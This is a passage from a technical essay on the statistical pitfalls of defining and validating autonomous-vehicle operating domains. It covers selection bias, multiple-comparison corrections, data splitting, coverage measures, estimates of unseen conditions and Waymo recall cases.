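The objection does show that some reuse is harmless. Rubin agrees with Kriegeskorte and colleagues that an analyst may reuse data if the second result is statistically independent of the first. If a developer excludes roads without lane markings because of how the cameras work, and decides this without looking at any failures, every test on the remaining roads can still be used. But it is easy to assume independence where there is none. Kriegeskorte and colleagues show that selecting voxels by their combined response to two conditions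 can bias the difference between the conditions if one has more data than the other. A developer who chose cells by average braking distance and then counted collisions in the same runs would probably get a biased count too, because a lucky run tends to look good on both measures.

### Bounds that allow for the choice

One way to rescue the existing tests is to calculate bounds that hold for all 1,000 cells at once. Whichever cells the developer then picks, their bounds are among the ones already covered. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the cells, which leaves 0.005% for each. For a clean cell with 20 tests, the bound is the value of *p* that solves

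(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.00005

which is 39%. The shuttle has only 40 cells and 30 runs in each, so its corrected bound is lower, at 20% per clean cell, compared with 9.5% for a cell named in advance. Neither figure would persuade a regulator.

To bring the bound for each of 1,000 cells down to 1%, the developer would need

ln(0.00005) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 985

clean tests per cell, or 985,000 tests if every cell gets the same number. A single cell named in advance needs about 300. The developer would also lose a lot of good territory, because a cell with a true failure rate of 0.1% has only a 37% chance of getting through 985 tests without a failure. Allowing a few failures would save more of these cells but would take still more tests.

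Neufeld, Perry and Witten also caution that such corrections control errors across all possible outcomes, not for the choice actually made. In one of their simulations, Bonferroni intervals with a target of 90% contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time on average when chance had led the analyst to pick the wrong candidate. The correction was least reliable for bad choices, which in driving would be the dangerous cells mistakenly approved.

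If the regulator only needs an average for the domain, a less expensive correction is to include the results from the cells that the developer excluded. The true failure rates of the cells that the developer kept cannot add up to more than those of all the cells. In Example B, the 20,000 tests produce about 218 failures, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.22% on the average rate across all 1,000 cells. Their rates therefore add up to at most 12.2. Even if the 894 cells in the domain accounted for that entire total, their average would be no higher than 1.4%.

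This bound is about six times the true rate of 0.235%, but it does not understate the risk, and it holds however the developer chose the regions. For the shuttle, if each of the 14 excluded combinations failed exactly once, the same calculation gives a bound of about 2.8% instead of 0.38%. A regulator can do this calculation only if the developer hands over the failures in the excluded combinations.

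### Conditional inference

Conditional inference accounts for the selection rule by calculating how likely a result was, given that it was good enough to be selected. Benjamini and Meir give a simple case in which researchers report a measurement only if it is above 1 or below −1, and its random error has a standard deviation of 1. A reported value of 1.05 is barely above the threshold, and the conditional estimate of the true value is 0.47. A reported value of 3.5 is far above the threshold, so the estimate hardly changes, at 3.48.

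A driving cell with no failures has no such margin, because zero failures is both the best possible result and the only one that qualifies. Since every cell the developer keeps must have a clean record, that record gives no evidence about the cell's failure rate, and the conditional upper bound is 100%. Neufeld, Perry and Witten warn that conditional inference can leave very little information when a result barely qualifies, and in this case it leaves none.

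Correcting for the selection would work better with a more tolerant rule. Suppose the developer in Example A keeps every cell with at most one failure in 20 tests. The domain would then contain about 358 cells with no failures and 377 with one. The apparent failure rate would be 2.6%, about half the true rate. But for a cell with failure rate *p*, the odds of one failure against none are 20*p*/(1 − *p*). The rule does not change these odds because it keeps cells with either result. Setting the expression equal to 377/358 gives *p* = 5%, the true rate.

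That calculation assumes that all the cells have the same failure rate. In Example B the rates differ, and the calculation would give 0.25% for a domain whose true rate is 0.51%. A developer would need a believable model of how rates vary between cells, and would need to have written down the selection rule and followed it exactly. Neufeld, Perry and Witten note that full conditional inference is unlikely to suit choices made through informal, unrecorded exploration. For example, the calculation would be impossible if an engineer had also dropped three junctions because they "felt wrong".

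### Data thinning and data fission

Other methods hide part of the information from whoever selects the regions, so that it can be used to measure risk afterwards. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, show how to split one observation into independent parts that add up to the original. For a count of failures in 20 tests, their method is equivalent to randomly dividing the tests into two groups of, say, 10 and counting the failures in each. If the developer has a separate record of each test, this is ordinary sample splitting.

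Splitting the tests into two piles gives a valid bound if it is done before anyone chooses the cells. In Example B, about 926 cells would pass all 10 tests in the first pile, including 35 bad ones. The second pile would then reveal about 44 failures in those cells, which gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on a true failure rate of 0.47%. But the resulting domain is about twice as dangerous as the one chosen on all 20 tests. Brain researchers face a similar trade-off. In one simulation by Benjamini and Meir, with 32 subjects and a true correlation of 0.5, using all the data detected about 75% of the real effects, while splitting it in half detected 25%.

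Thinning needs at least two tests per cell. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) proves that it is impossible to split a single pass-or-fail result into independent parts. This would rule out thinning for expensive track tests that a developer runs only once in each set of conditions.

Data fission, which Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Data fission*, can handle a single result because it does not require the parts to be independent. It has three steps:

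1. Someone adds random noise to the results.
2. The developer chooses the domain using only the noisy version.
3. An analyst looks at the original results and calculates how likely they were given the noisy ones.

For pass-or-fail data, the noise consists of reversing each result with a fixed probability, for example 20%. Some of the passes that the developer sees are then failures in disguise. If the true failure rate is *p*, the share of displayed passes that conceal a failure is

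0.2*p* ÷ (0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*))

This is 2.7% when *p* is 10% and 0.25% when *p* is 1%. The analyst can estimate *p* from the number of concealed failures in the chosen cells. Because the developer did not know which passes were real, the clean-looking record no longer guarantees the result. Green and Taylor (2025), in *Inference for location and height of peaks of a standardized field*, report that a related technique helps when researchers pick out high points in noisy maps. The researchers select the points on a noisier copy and then measure them with the full data, which gives shorter intervals when few points qualify.

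Fission would be awkward on a driving domain. With a 20% reversal rate, even a perfect cell would show about four false failures in 20 tests, and only about 1% of perfect cells would show none. The developer would therefore have to give up the zero-failure rule and accept a less accurate boundary. Varying failure rates would again complicate the analysis. In *Discussion of "Data fission"*, Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024) complain that the original paper gives little practical guidance for data of this kind.

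The hardest condition to meet is that the developer must not know the original results when choosing the domain. Engineers normally watch their own tests, so they would still know which junction the car failed at even if noise were added to the recorded results. Someone else would have to run the tests, or at least withhold the results from the start. A developer willing to arrange that could more easily choose the domain using all the existing tests and have it judged on new ones.

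## Redrawing the boundary after each failure

A developer can get a clean record without sorting hundreds of cells into lucky and unlucky ones. It can start with a wide domain, wait for failures, and exclude a condition they have in common. Sometimes this is learning from experience, but a short list of failures will nearly always have something in common, whether or not it caused them.

### How often chance supplies a condition

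Suppose the shuttle fails three of 1,000 tests, for reasons unrelated to anything the developer records. For every test, the developer records ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether cars were parked on the left and whether it was a weekday. Each attribute is "yes" in half the tests, independently of the others.

Take the first attribute. The second failure has the same value as the first with probability 1/2, and so does the third, so all three agree with probability 1/4. The chance that they disagree on all ten attributes is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The chance that they agree on at least one is therefore

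1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

If all three failures happened beside cars parked on the left, the developer can exclude streets with cars parked on the left. About 500 tests remain, and the shuttle passed all of them. It has not changed, and on the remaining streets it will still fail about three times in every 1,000 trips.

The chance of finding such a coincidence rises with the number of attributes and falls with the number of failures:

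| Unrelated failures | 10 attributes | 20 attributes | 50 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 48% | 72% | 96% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 9.3% |

If ten failures all share a value, it is unlikely to be a coincidence, but nobody should wait for a tenth collision before acting.

Failures are also less likely to share a rare condition by chance. Suppose each attribute has a value that occurs in only 5% of tests. Three unrelated failures will all have the rare value of a given attribute about once in 8,000 times, and of at least one attribute in ten about once in 800. Such a match is real evidence that the failures are related, provided the developer had only ten attributes to search.

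### Why finer boundaries fit more noise

Excluding half the domain is a large loss, so the developer will want a narrower condition. In the same example, the three failures share values on at least two attributes 76% of the time and on at least three 47% of the time. If they share three, the developer can exclude only the tests that have all three values, which removes an eighth of the domain. About 870 clean tests remain, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.34% on the failure rate. Keeping the whole domain and counting the three failures would have given a bound of 0.77%.

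A determined developer can always exclude the exact combination of attributes in which each failure occurred. Ten two-valued attributes make 1,024 combinations, so if the shuttle fails at random in 20 of its 1,000 tests, these exclusions remove at most 2% of the domain. The remaining 960 or so tests, all free of failures, give an upper bound of 0.31% on the failure rate, although the true rate is still 2%.

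Learning theory is the mathematics of how well a rule fitted to one set of data will do on new data. Its central concern is the gap between fitted error, measured on the data that shaped the rule, and true error. One textbook result extends the rule of three, and applying it to operating domains is an inference. Suppose the developer could have drawn any of *M* boundaries, all listed before testing. The Bonferroni correction then divides the 5% chance of error among the boundaries, as it did among the cells, and the upper bound on the true failure rate becomes

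*p* ≈ (3 + ln *M*)/*n*

where *n* is the number of tests inside the chosen domain. With only one possible boundary, ln *M* is zero and the formula is the ordinary rule of three. If the developer may exclude one value of one attribute, there are 20 possible boundaries and the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Allowing combinations of up to three values makes 1,160 boundaries, and the 870 clean tests then support a bound of about 1.2% instead of 0.34%. If the developer may exclude any set of the 1,024 combinations, *M* is 2¹⁰²⁴ and the bound from 960 clean tests is 74%, which is useless.

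The formula overestimates the evidence needed, since many of those boundaries are nearly identical, but it still shows why a detailed boundary needs more evidence than a simple one. Numerical limits increase the evidence needed further, because a limit on rain or speed can be set at almost any value.

*M* also has to include every boundary that the developer would have considered if the failures had been different. Outsiders can rarely identify these boundaries. Reyes, Dieste and colleagues (2020), in *Publication Bias*, discuss the equivalent problem in research, HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), and point out that readers cannot detect it when researchers present a late hypothesis as an original one. In 49 software-engineering experiments, they found about three times as many statistical tests as stated hypotheses. They thought honest exploration of a poorly understood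 subject was a more likely explanation than manipulation. Developers should also be presumed honest, but honesty does not make *M* any smaller, and a regulator could estimate it only from a log of the amendments.

### Limits refined from parking simulations

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) automate the redrawing of the boundary in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. Their example is valet parking, in which a driver leaves the car at a drop-off area and the car parks itself.

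The method starts well, by identifying conditions that could plausibly matter before looking at any failures. It takes a hazard, such as the car not detecting a pedestrian, and traces its possible causes with a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to produce it. The resulting conditions include rain, fog, snow, lighting, sun angle and speed. The method then divides these into bands, following an industry guide.

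Noise can get in at the next step. Simulated runs may show that the car is unsafe even within the original limits, so a decision tree learns new ones from the simulation traces. The hazard analysis has already determined which attributes are relevant, but it doesn't constrain the thresholds, the combinations, or which side of each threshold the tree labels safe.

The published example has seven rules, and some of them look wrong. One puts speeds above 43.79 outside the domain. Another, for the same light, fog and sun, puts speeds above 56.64 inside it if rain is at most 1.84. Under those conditions, a car traveling at 60 in light rain would be both inside and outside the domain. At speeds above 56.64 in heavier rain, fog values up to 2,615.18 are inside the domain and greater values are outside. The rules have no units, but elsewhere in the paper fog is a visibility distance in meters. If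 that applies here, the rules allow the car to drive in poor visibility but not in clearer air.

The speeds in the refined rules are also odd, assuming they are in kilometers per hour like the paper's other speeds. An earlier valet parking study, *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023), limits its car to 2.8 meters per second, or about 10 km/h. Several of the refined rules concern speeds more than four times that limit.

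A labeling or printing mistake could explain these oddities, or the tree could be overfitted. Readers can't tell which, because Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance report no validation of the refined limits. They give no number of traces, no accuracy figure and no test on traces that the tree had not seen. Their demonstration in CARLA, a driving simulator, covers a different part of the method, a confidence score that the car calculates as it drives. They offer the rules as an illustration and don't claim that the rules prove the car safe. Anyone who put such limits into a safety case would have to validate them.

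*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) also uses decision trees to find conditions that lead to failure, but checks them more thoroughly. The researchers measured the trees' accuracy, precision and recall. They also showed the rules for one system to a domain expert, and the rules matched the expert's intuition. Expert approval is fairly weak evidence, since most people can think of a reason for a rule once they have seen it. But the researchers also found that expert judgment alone would have missed many of the rules, so engineers should not have to think of every exclusion before they see any failures. Failures can suggest an exclusion, as long as engineers then test it against other evidence.

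### Exclusions with a known cause

Restricting a system after finding a real hazard is sound engineering, even after a single failure. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The change covered all 3,791 affected vehicles, and Waymo made it before a permanent fix was ready.

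People already knew that deep water can make a car lose control, so the developer did not have to search through ten attributes to find the connection or run a statistical test to justify that decision.

Knowing the cause does not guarantee that the exclusion will work. *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (AJC, 2026) reports that more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour on May 20. Several Waymo cars got into difficulty, and one needed recovery. One passenger said her car got stuck three times on a single journey (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, AJC, 2026). Waymo said the flooding began before the authorities had sent a flash flood advisory, although it also uses other weather information. It is unclear whether the cars were on the faster roads that the April exclusion covered. But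 the case does show that excluding deep water is difficult in practice, because the company has to predict when and where it will occur.

An exclusion is weaker still if it depends on the car recognizing a condition that it has trouble detecting. In June 2026, Waymo decided on another recall, for which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes software improvements to keep cars out of freeway construction zones and help them detect when they are in one. In November, after repeated incursions into work zones, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's driverless operation on freeways altogether, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Excluding only the construction zones would have cost Waymo less, but it would have depended on the cars detecting the zones or on a map showing where they were.

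### Low sun and a camera

Low sun is a good case for separating a justified exclusion from a convenient one. The danger is real. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024, after four cars using it crashed on entering areas with sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation has since grown to nine crashes. Full Self-Driving is driver assistance and not an ADS, but its cameras are exposed to the same glare. Officials are concerned that the camera-only system does not properly detect poor visibility or warn the driver, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

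Suppose the shuttle fails three of 1,000 tests, and all three were among the 50 run with the sun low and straight ahead. The developer wants to exclude those conditions from the approved operating domain.

The first point in the developer's favor is that the cause was known independently of the failures. Direct sunlight can overwhelm part of a camera's image and scatter inside the lens, which hides nearby objects. Hawkins's guidance already lists oblique sunlight as a problem for cameras, so an engineer could have written this exclusion before the first test, but would have had no comparable reason to exclude weekdays.

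An explanation for the failures should also predict something new. If glare is responsible, the shuttle should fail more often when it drives toward the low sun than when it drives away from it at the same hour, and the difference should disappear under thick cloud. The developer could make 100 fresh runs toward the sun and decide beforehand to count two or more failures as confirmation. If the sun is irrelevant and the failure rate is 0.3% everywhere, there is a 3.7% chance of two or more failures. If the failure rate in glare is 6% (3 in 50), the chance is 98%. An estimate based on three failures could easily be too high, but even at a true rate of 3% the chance would be 81%. Another 100 runs in the opposite direction at the same hour would help rule out rush-hour traffic as the cause.

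If the failures came from a simulator, the developer should first check that the simulator itself did not cause them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes doing this by repeating each failing test several times on simulators that were not used to find it. In the paper's example, only one of three failing tests fails every time on both simulators. This check matters for glare, which a simulator may draw badly or leave out.

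The developer then has to decide where "low" ends. Suppose the three failures occurred with the sun at 4, 7 and 11 degrees above the horizon. Setting the limit at 11 degrees would exclude all of them, but by the ranking argument that the DLR researchers used for their threshold, there is a one-in-four chance that the next glare failure will occur with the sun higher still. It would take 19 failures to bring that chance down to 5%. A better solution is to add a margin, for example by setting the limit at 20 degrees, and to test between 11 and 20 to see whether the problem continues there.

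Another reason to leave a margin is that many algorithms fail completely when conditions even slightly violate the assumptions of their operational design domain (ODD), according to *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022), an account of software for driverless racing cars. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) suggests designing for a somewhat wider domain than the system is expected to encounter, though it calls validating ODDs an open research question.

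A limit on low sun is easy to enforce because the shuttle can calculate the sun's position from its clock, location and heading, without relying on the dazzled camera. But a glass building can reflect sunlight into the lens when the sun is behind the shuttle, and a rule based on the sun's height and direction would miss this. A developer who knows that sunlight dazzled the camera can test for reflections too, whereas a decision tree trained on the three failures would not identify them as a risk.

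Even if the exclusion passes all these checks, the other 950 tests contain no failures only because the developer removed the condition in which all the failures occurred. The evidence about glare justifies keeping the shuttle off the road when the sun is low. The developer needs new tests for the rest of the domain, and must not move the boundary again if one fails.

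## Failures that the tests never reach

Fresh tests expose a clean record that came from luck, but they don't help if they repeat the wrong mix of conditions used in the old tests. If the shuttle skids on snow and the developer tests it only in dry weather and light rain, another million runs won't reveal the problem.

Tests can fail to represent real driving in three ways. The developer may test a condition far less often than passengers will meet it. The domain may include a condition that the developer never tested. Or the domain's description may not mention the condition, as the motorway specification quoted earlier did not mention fog, so nobody thinks to test it. Reweighting the results by how often each condition occurs can correct for the first problem but not the other two, because there are no results to reweight.

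### Conditions tested too rarely

Suppose rain at night makes up 1% of a developer's tests but 10% of real driving inside the domain. The system fails 2% of the time in night rain and 0.1% of the time in all other conditions. Over a very large number of tests, the apparent failure rate will be

0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.119%

while the rate in real driving will be

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.29%

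The system fails nearly two and a half times as often in service as it did in testing, although the developer discarded nothing and no test was passed by luck. The rates differ because the test distribution doesn't match the operating distribution, which is how often each condition occurs in real driving inside the domain. More tests in the same proportions would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.119%.

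*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a simple example of the same effect. An image classifier recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs correctly measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs correctly measures 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would get an accuracy of 90.7%.

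Either tester could have reached that figure by reweighting, which means multiplying the result for each condition by that condition's share of real use instead of its share of the tests. In the driving example, each failure in night rain counts 10 times (10% ÷ 1%) and each failure elsewhere counts about 0.91 times (90% ÷ 99%). If 10,000 tests produce 2 failures in night rain and 10 elsewhere, the reweighted rate is about 29 in 10,000, or 0.29%.

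But that estimate now depends mostly on the 100 tests in night rain. Those tests have a 13% chance of producing no failures, in which case the reweighted rate would be about 0.09%, even lower than before. With the expected two failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in night rain is about 6%, three times the true rate. The developer would do better to run 1,000 of the 10,000 tests in night rain, because that many would almost certainly produce at least one failure.

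Someone also has to know the operating distribution. Weather records can show how often it rains, but few records show how often rain, darkness and a nearby cyclist occur together. The same technical report therefore proposes specifying how often each condition occurs by itself, describing how the conditions depend on one another, and using an algorithm to calculate how often the combinations occur.

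Reweighting also requires the failure rate in each condition to be the same in the tests as on the road. If the developer tested "night rain" as drizzle on a well-lit track, giving those tests ten times the weight will not show what happens in a downpour on an unlit lane. The requirement resembles the machine learning assumption in "covariate shift", which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same, as when a vision model that learned from daytime images has to work at night.

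Approving the cells that have no recorded failures makes sparse testing more dangerous, because a cell is most likely to have a clean record when the developer has hardly tested it. If the system's true failure rate in a cell is 2%, the chance of recording no failures there is 13% after 100 tests, 55% after 30, 82% after 10 and 100% with no tests.

### Named conditions with no tests

Reweighting cannot help with an untested condition, because there is no measured failure rate to multiply. If the developer had run no tests in night rain, the failure rate there could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the rate for the whole domain anything from 0.09% to 10.09%. The developer cannot safely assume that night rain is no worse than dry nights or wet days, because some hazards exist only in combination. For example, headlights glare off a road when it is both wet and dark, so tests on dry nights and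 wet afternoons would miss the glare.

A domain can easily have more combinations than anyone could test. Ten attributes with five values each make almost 10 million. An ODD coverage measure counts how many of the combinations the tests have reached. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, developed one at DLR for aviation, where the European regulator expects applicants to show that their tests cover the whole ODD. Their method has four main steps:

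1. Engineers combine closely related parameters where they can do so safely, and work out how the remaining ones depend on one another.
2. They remove combinations that are physically impossible or not critical to safety.
3. They divide each parameter's range into bins and list every remaining combination of bins.
4. They check which combinations contain at least one data point from a test, and turn the empty ones into new tests.

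Coverage is complete only when no combination is empty.

The researchers tried this on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 1.97 million records from earlier simulations. Those records covered 6,455 of 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. After the researchers removed irrelevant combinations, the records covered 2,001 of the remaining 76,416, or 2.62%. Low coverage was expected because the earlier simulations weren't designed for it. There were about 300 records for every combination reached, which shows that a large number of tests can still have little variety. The flight records behind DLR's kernel method had also missed large parts of the domain.

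The researchers removed combinations in which a near miss was physically impossible. Their aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and the other aircraft flies level. In the ten seconds before the closest approach, the vertical gap can therefore shrink by at most 533 feet. A near miss, which they define as less than 100 feet of vertical separation, cannot happen if the gap starts at more than about 633 feet. An engineer can make this exclusion without seeing any test results, whereas the shuttle developer removed 14 cells because they had produced failures.

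As Stefani and colleagues note, coverage does not measure safety. A combination counts as covered once it has one data point, whether or not the system behaved correctly there. The shuttle had covered all 40 of its combinations before anyone looked at the results. Even a pass on the only test in a combination shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate there is at most 95%.

The score also depends on which parameters the engineers include. The aviation researchers left out the system's previous advice to the pilot and held the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, which cut the number of combinations from 55 million to 192,000. Their tests could cover all 192,000 without including any aircraft that climbs or descends toward the one under test.

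Coverage also counts every combination of conditions equally, however rarely it occurs. This helps developers find rare conditions. If a combination occurs once in a million encounters, a developer sampling at random would need about 3 million encounters for a 95% chance of meeting it, but a developer working from a list of untested combinations can set up the test directly. To estimate the failure rate in service, a developer would still have to weight the results by how often each combination occurs in operation.

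### Conditions that the description does not name

A coverage measure can list only combinations of attributes that somebody has named. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2024) argue that no description of an operating domain can be complete. An engineer could describe an intersection by its lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users, then add the weather and the light, then the color and texture of every object, but the possible combinations eventually become practically infinite. The world also changes. The paper's example is electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets used to develop detectors, so a car would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

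A condition can fall under a named attribute and still be new to the software. Hodge and colleagues describe two traffic signs that a car built for Europe might fail to recognize: a Chinese sign, which is outside the car's domain, and a rare European sign, which is inside it but which the model may not have learned from the few training images available. A domain description that simply allows roads with traffic signs would not reveal this gap.

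Nobody can list the conditions that nobody has thought of, but it is possible to estimate how often they will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Good was concerned with sampling animal species, so using the Good–Turing estimate for driving here is an inference. Suppose a test fleet logs 10,000 encounters and sorts them into types, such as "cyclist overtaking" or "mattress in the lane". If 40 types occur exactly once, the chance that the next encounter belongs to a type not yet seen is about

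40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4%

Of the 10,000 encounters in the log, 40 are of a type that appears only once. Each of those 40 is new compared with the other 9,999, while every remaining encounter has at least one match. The next encounter should therefore be of a new type about 0.4% of the time.

Most of these new types may be harmless. Abrecht and colleagues point out that if a car mistakes an unfamiliar sign for another that also requires stopping, it will still stop. But if the system failed every time it encountered a new type, its failure rate would rise by 0.4 percentage points, more than the entire 0.29% in the night-rain example.

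The estimate depends on some demanding assumptions:

- **The future resembles the log.** Ten thousand encounters in summer cannot show how often new types will appear in winter.
- **The encounters are independent.** If one street festival produces 50 encounters with people on stilts, that type no longer looks like a one-off, although the fleet met it on a single occasion.
- **Someone has chosen sensible types.** With very broad types there are no one-offs, and the estimate is zero. With very detailed types every encounter is unique, and the estimate is 100%.
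- **The log records new types as new.** If the car classifies scooter riders as pedestrians and nobody checks, they will appear in the log as a familiar type.

The log must also come from ordinary driving, because testers who search for failures will encounter rare types more often than passengers do.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on may never make a car safe enough if most of the danger comes from a huge number of different surprises, each extremely rare. Suppose that in each of two towns, one encounter in 1,000 is a surprise that the car cannot handle, but one town has 10 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000. The developer drives through 100,000 encounters in each town and then fixes every problem found.

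| | 10 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Surprises met | about 100 | about 100 |
| Kinds met and fixed | 10 | about 100 |
| Good–Turing estimate from the log | about 0% | about 0.1% |
| Rate of surprises before the fixes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Rate of surprises after the fixes | about 0% | 0.0999% |

In the town with 100,000 kinds of surprise, the developer has made about a hundred repairs and the car is hardly any safer. If the developer excluded each surprise from the domain instead of fixing it, the record would be perfectly clean, but the next 100,000 encounters would still include about 100 new surprises. Abrecht and colleagues also warn about heavy tails, in which rare events remain too likely to neglect. Real roads probably lie between the two towns. A car can also have general defenses against many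 kinds of surprise at once, such as slowing down for anything it can't identify.

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise when nothing has broken, classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Tests have not reached the unknown hazardous scenarios. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the standard requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring their vehicles in service in case that judgment was wrong. The shuttle's 780 clean runs would not meet this requirement, because they all took place in scenarios the developer already knew about. A Good–Turing estimate from ordinary driving could form part of the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

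### Failures on permitted roads

Waymo has reported several failures in places and conditions where its cars were allowed to drive. These cases show that a system that has driven a great deal can still fail inside its domain, but they are not evidence that Waymo defined its domain by the tests its cars had passed.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. The city was already part of Waymo's permitted area before California enlarged that area in November, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the cars stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

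Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes asks for confirmation before proceeding. So many cars asked at once that the requests backed up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo said the confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

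A test of one car at one dark signal could have gone perfectly, because it would not have included many other cars requesting help at the same moment. A description of the road, weather and traffic around a single car would also leave out this condition. The outage also illustrates the problem with assuming independence in the Good–Turing estimate, because a single power cut produced thousands of encounters with dark signals.

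A single named condition, such as a freeway construction zone, can cover very different situations. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, according to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. They had failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo again restricted freeway driving, which it began to resume on June 25 after updating the software.

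In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after cars had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Both came days after California barred the company from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). A coverage measure with one bin for "freeway construction zone" would have counted the condition as covered after a single test at a closed ramp, without requiring a test with cones.

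Waymo's domain also included flooded roads at first. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo described the restrictions it introduced on April 20, 2026 as a change to the "approved scope of operation", so the scope had previously included the conditions those restrictions excluded. A month later, the company suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather (SFist, 2026).

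According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software already included features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, which sometimes led it to conclude wrongly that the car was in the bus's way. Waymo learned of 12 traffic citations connected with this behavior but no collisions, and recalled 3,067 vehicles.

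Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving by July 2025, according to NHTSA. Those miles came before the August software release, so they could not have revealed a fault it introduced. Stopped school buses were familiar from earlier driving, but the new software had encountered few of them.

Waymo finished installing a correction on November 17. On January 12, 2026, one of its cars in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry street, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator. A domain description based on roads,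 weather and light would have classed these conditions among the easiest, and tests of the car alone would not have included the worker's mistake.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. According to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency's filing states that "a majority" of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after the software fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate.

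## Held-out validation of a frozen boundary

A developer can draw the boundary in any way it likes, provided that it then tests the result again. The new tests must be held-out tests, meaning that they had no part in building the system or drawing the boundary. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer draws the boundary from one set of tests.
2. The developer freezes the boundary and the software, so that neither can change in response to the new tests.
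3. The developer decides how many new tests to run, what counts as a failure and how low the failure rate must be.
4. The developer samples the new tests from the operating distribution inside the boundary. For the shuttle, this could mean picking trips at random from the planned timetable and running them over enough weeks to meet the usual weather.
5. The developer reports every result.

Freezing the boundary makes the rule of three valid again, because the developer has named the population before seeing any of the held-out results. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this kind of split stays valid even when the selection was an informal exploration that nobody recorded. The rule therefore applies even though the engineer dropped three junctions because they "felt wrong".

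### Fresh tests in Example B

In Example B, the developer ran 20 tests per cell and kept 894 cells with a true failure rate of 0.235%. The kept cells had no failures in these tests, which gave a naive upper bound of 0.017%. On average, 5,000 fresh tests spread evenly over the domain should produce about 12 failures, but they would produce fewer than one if the naive bound were right.

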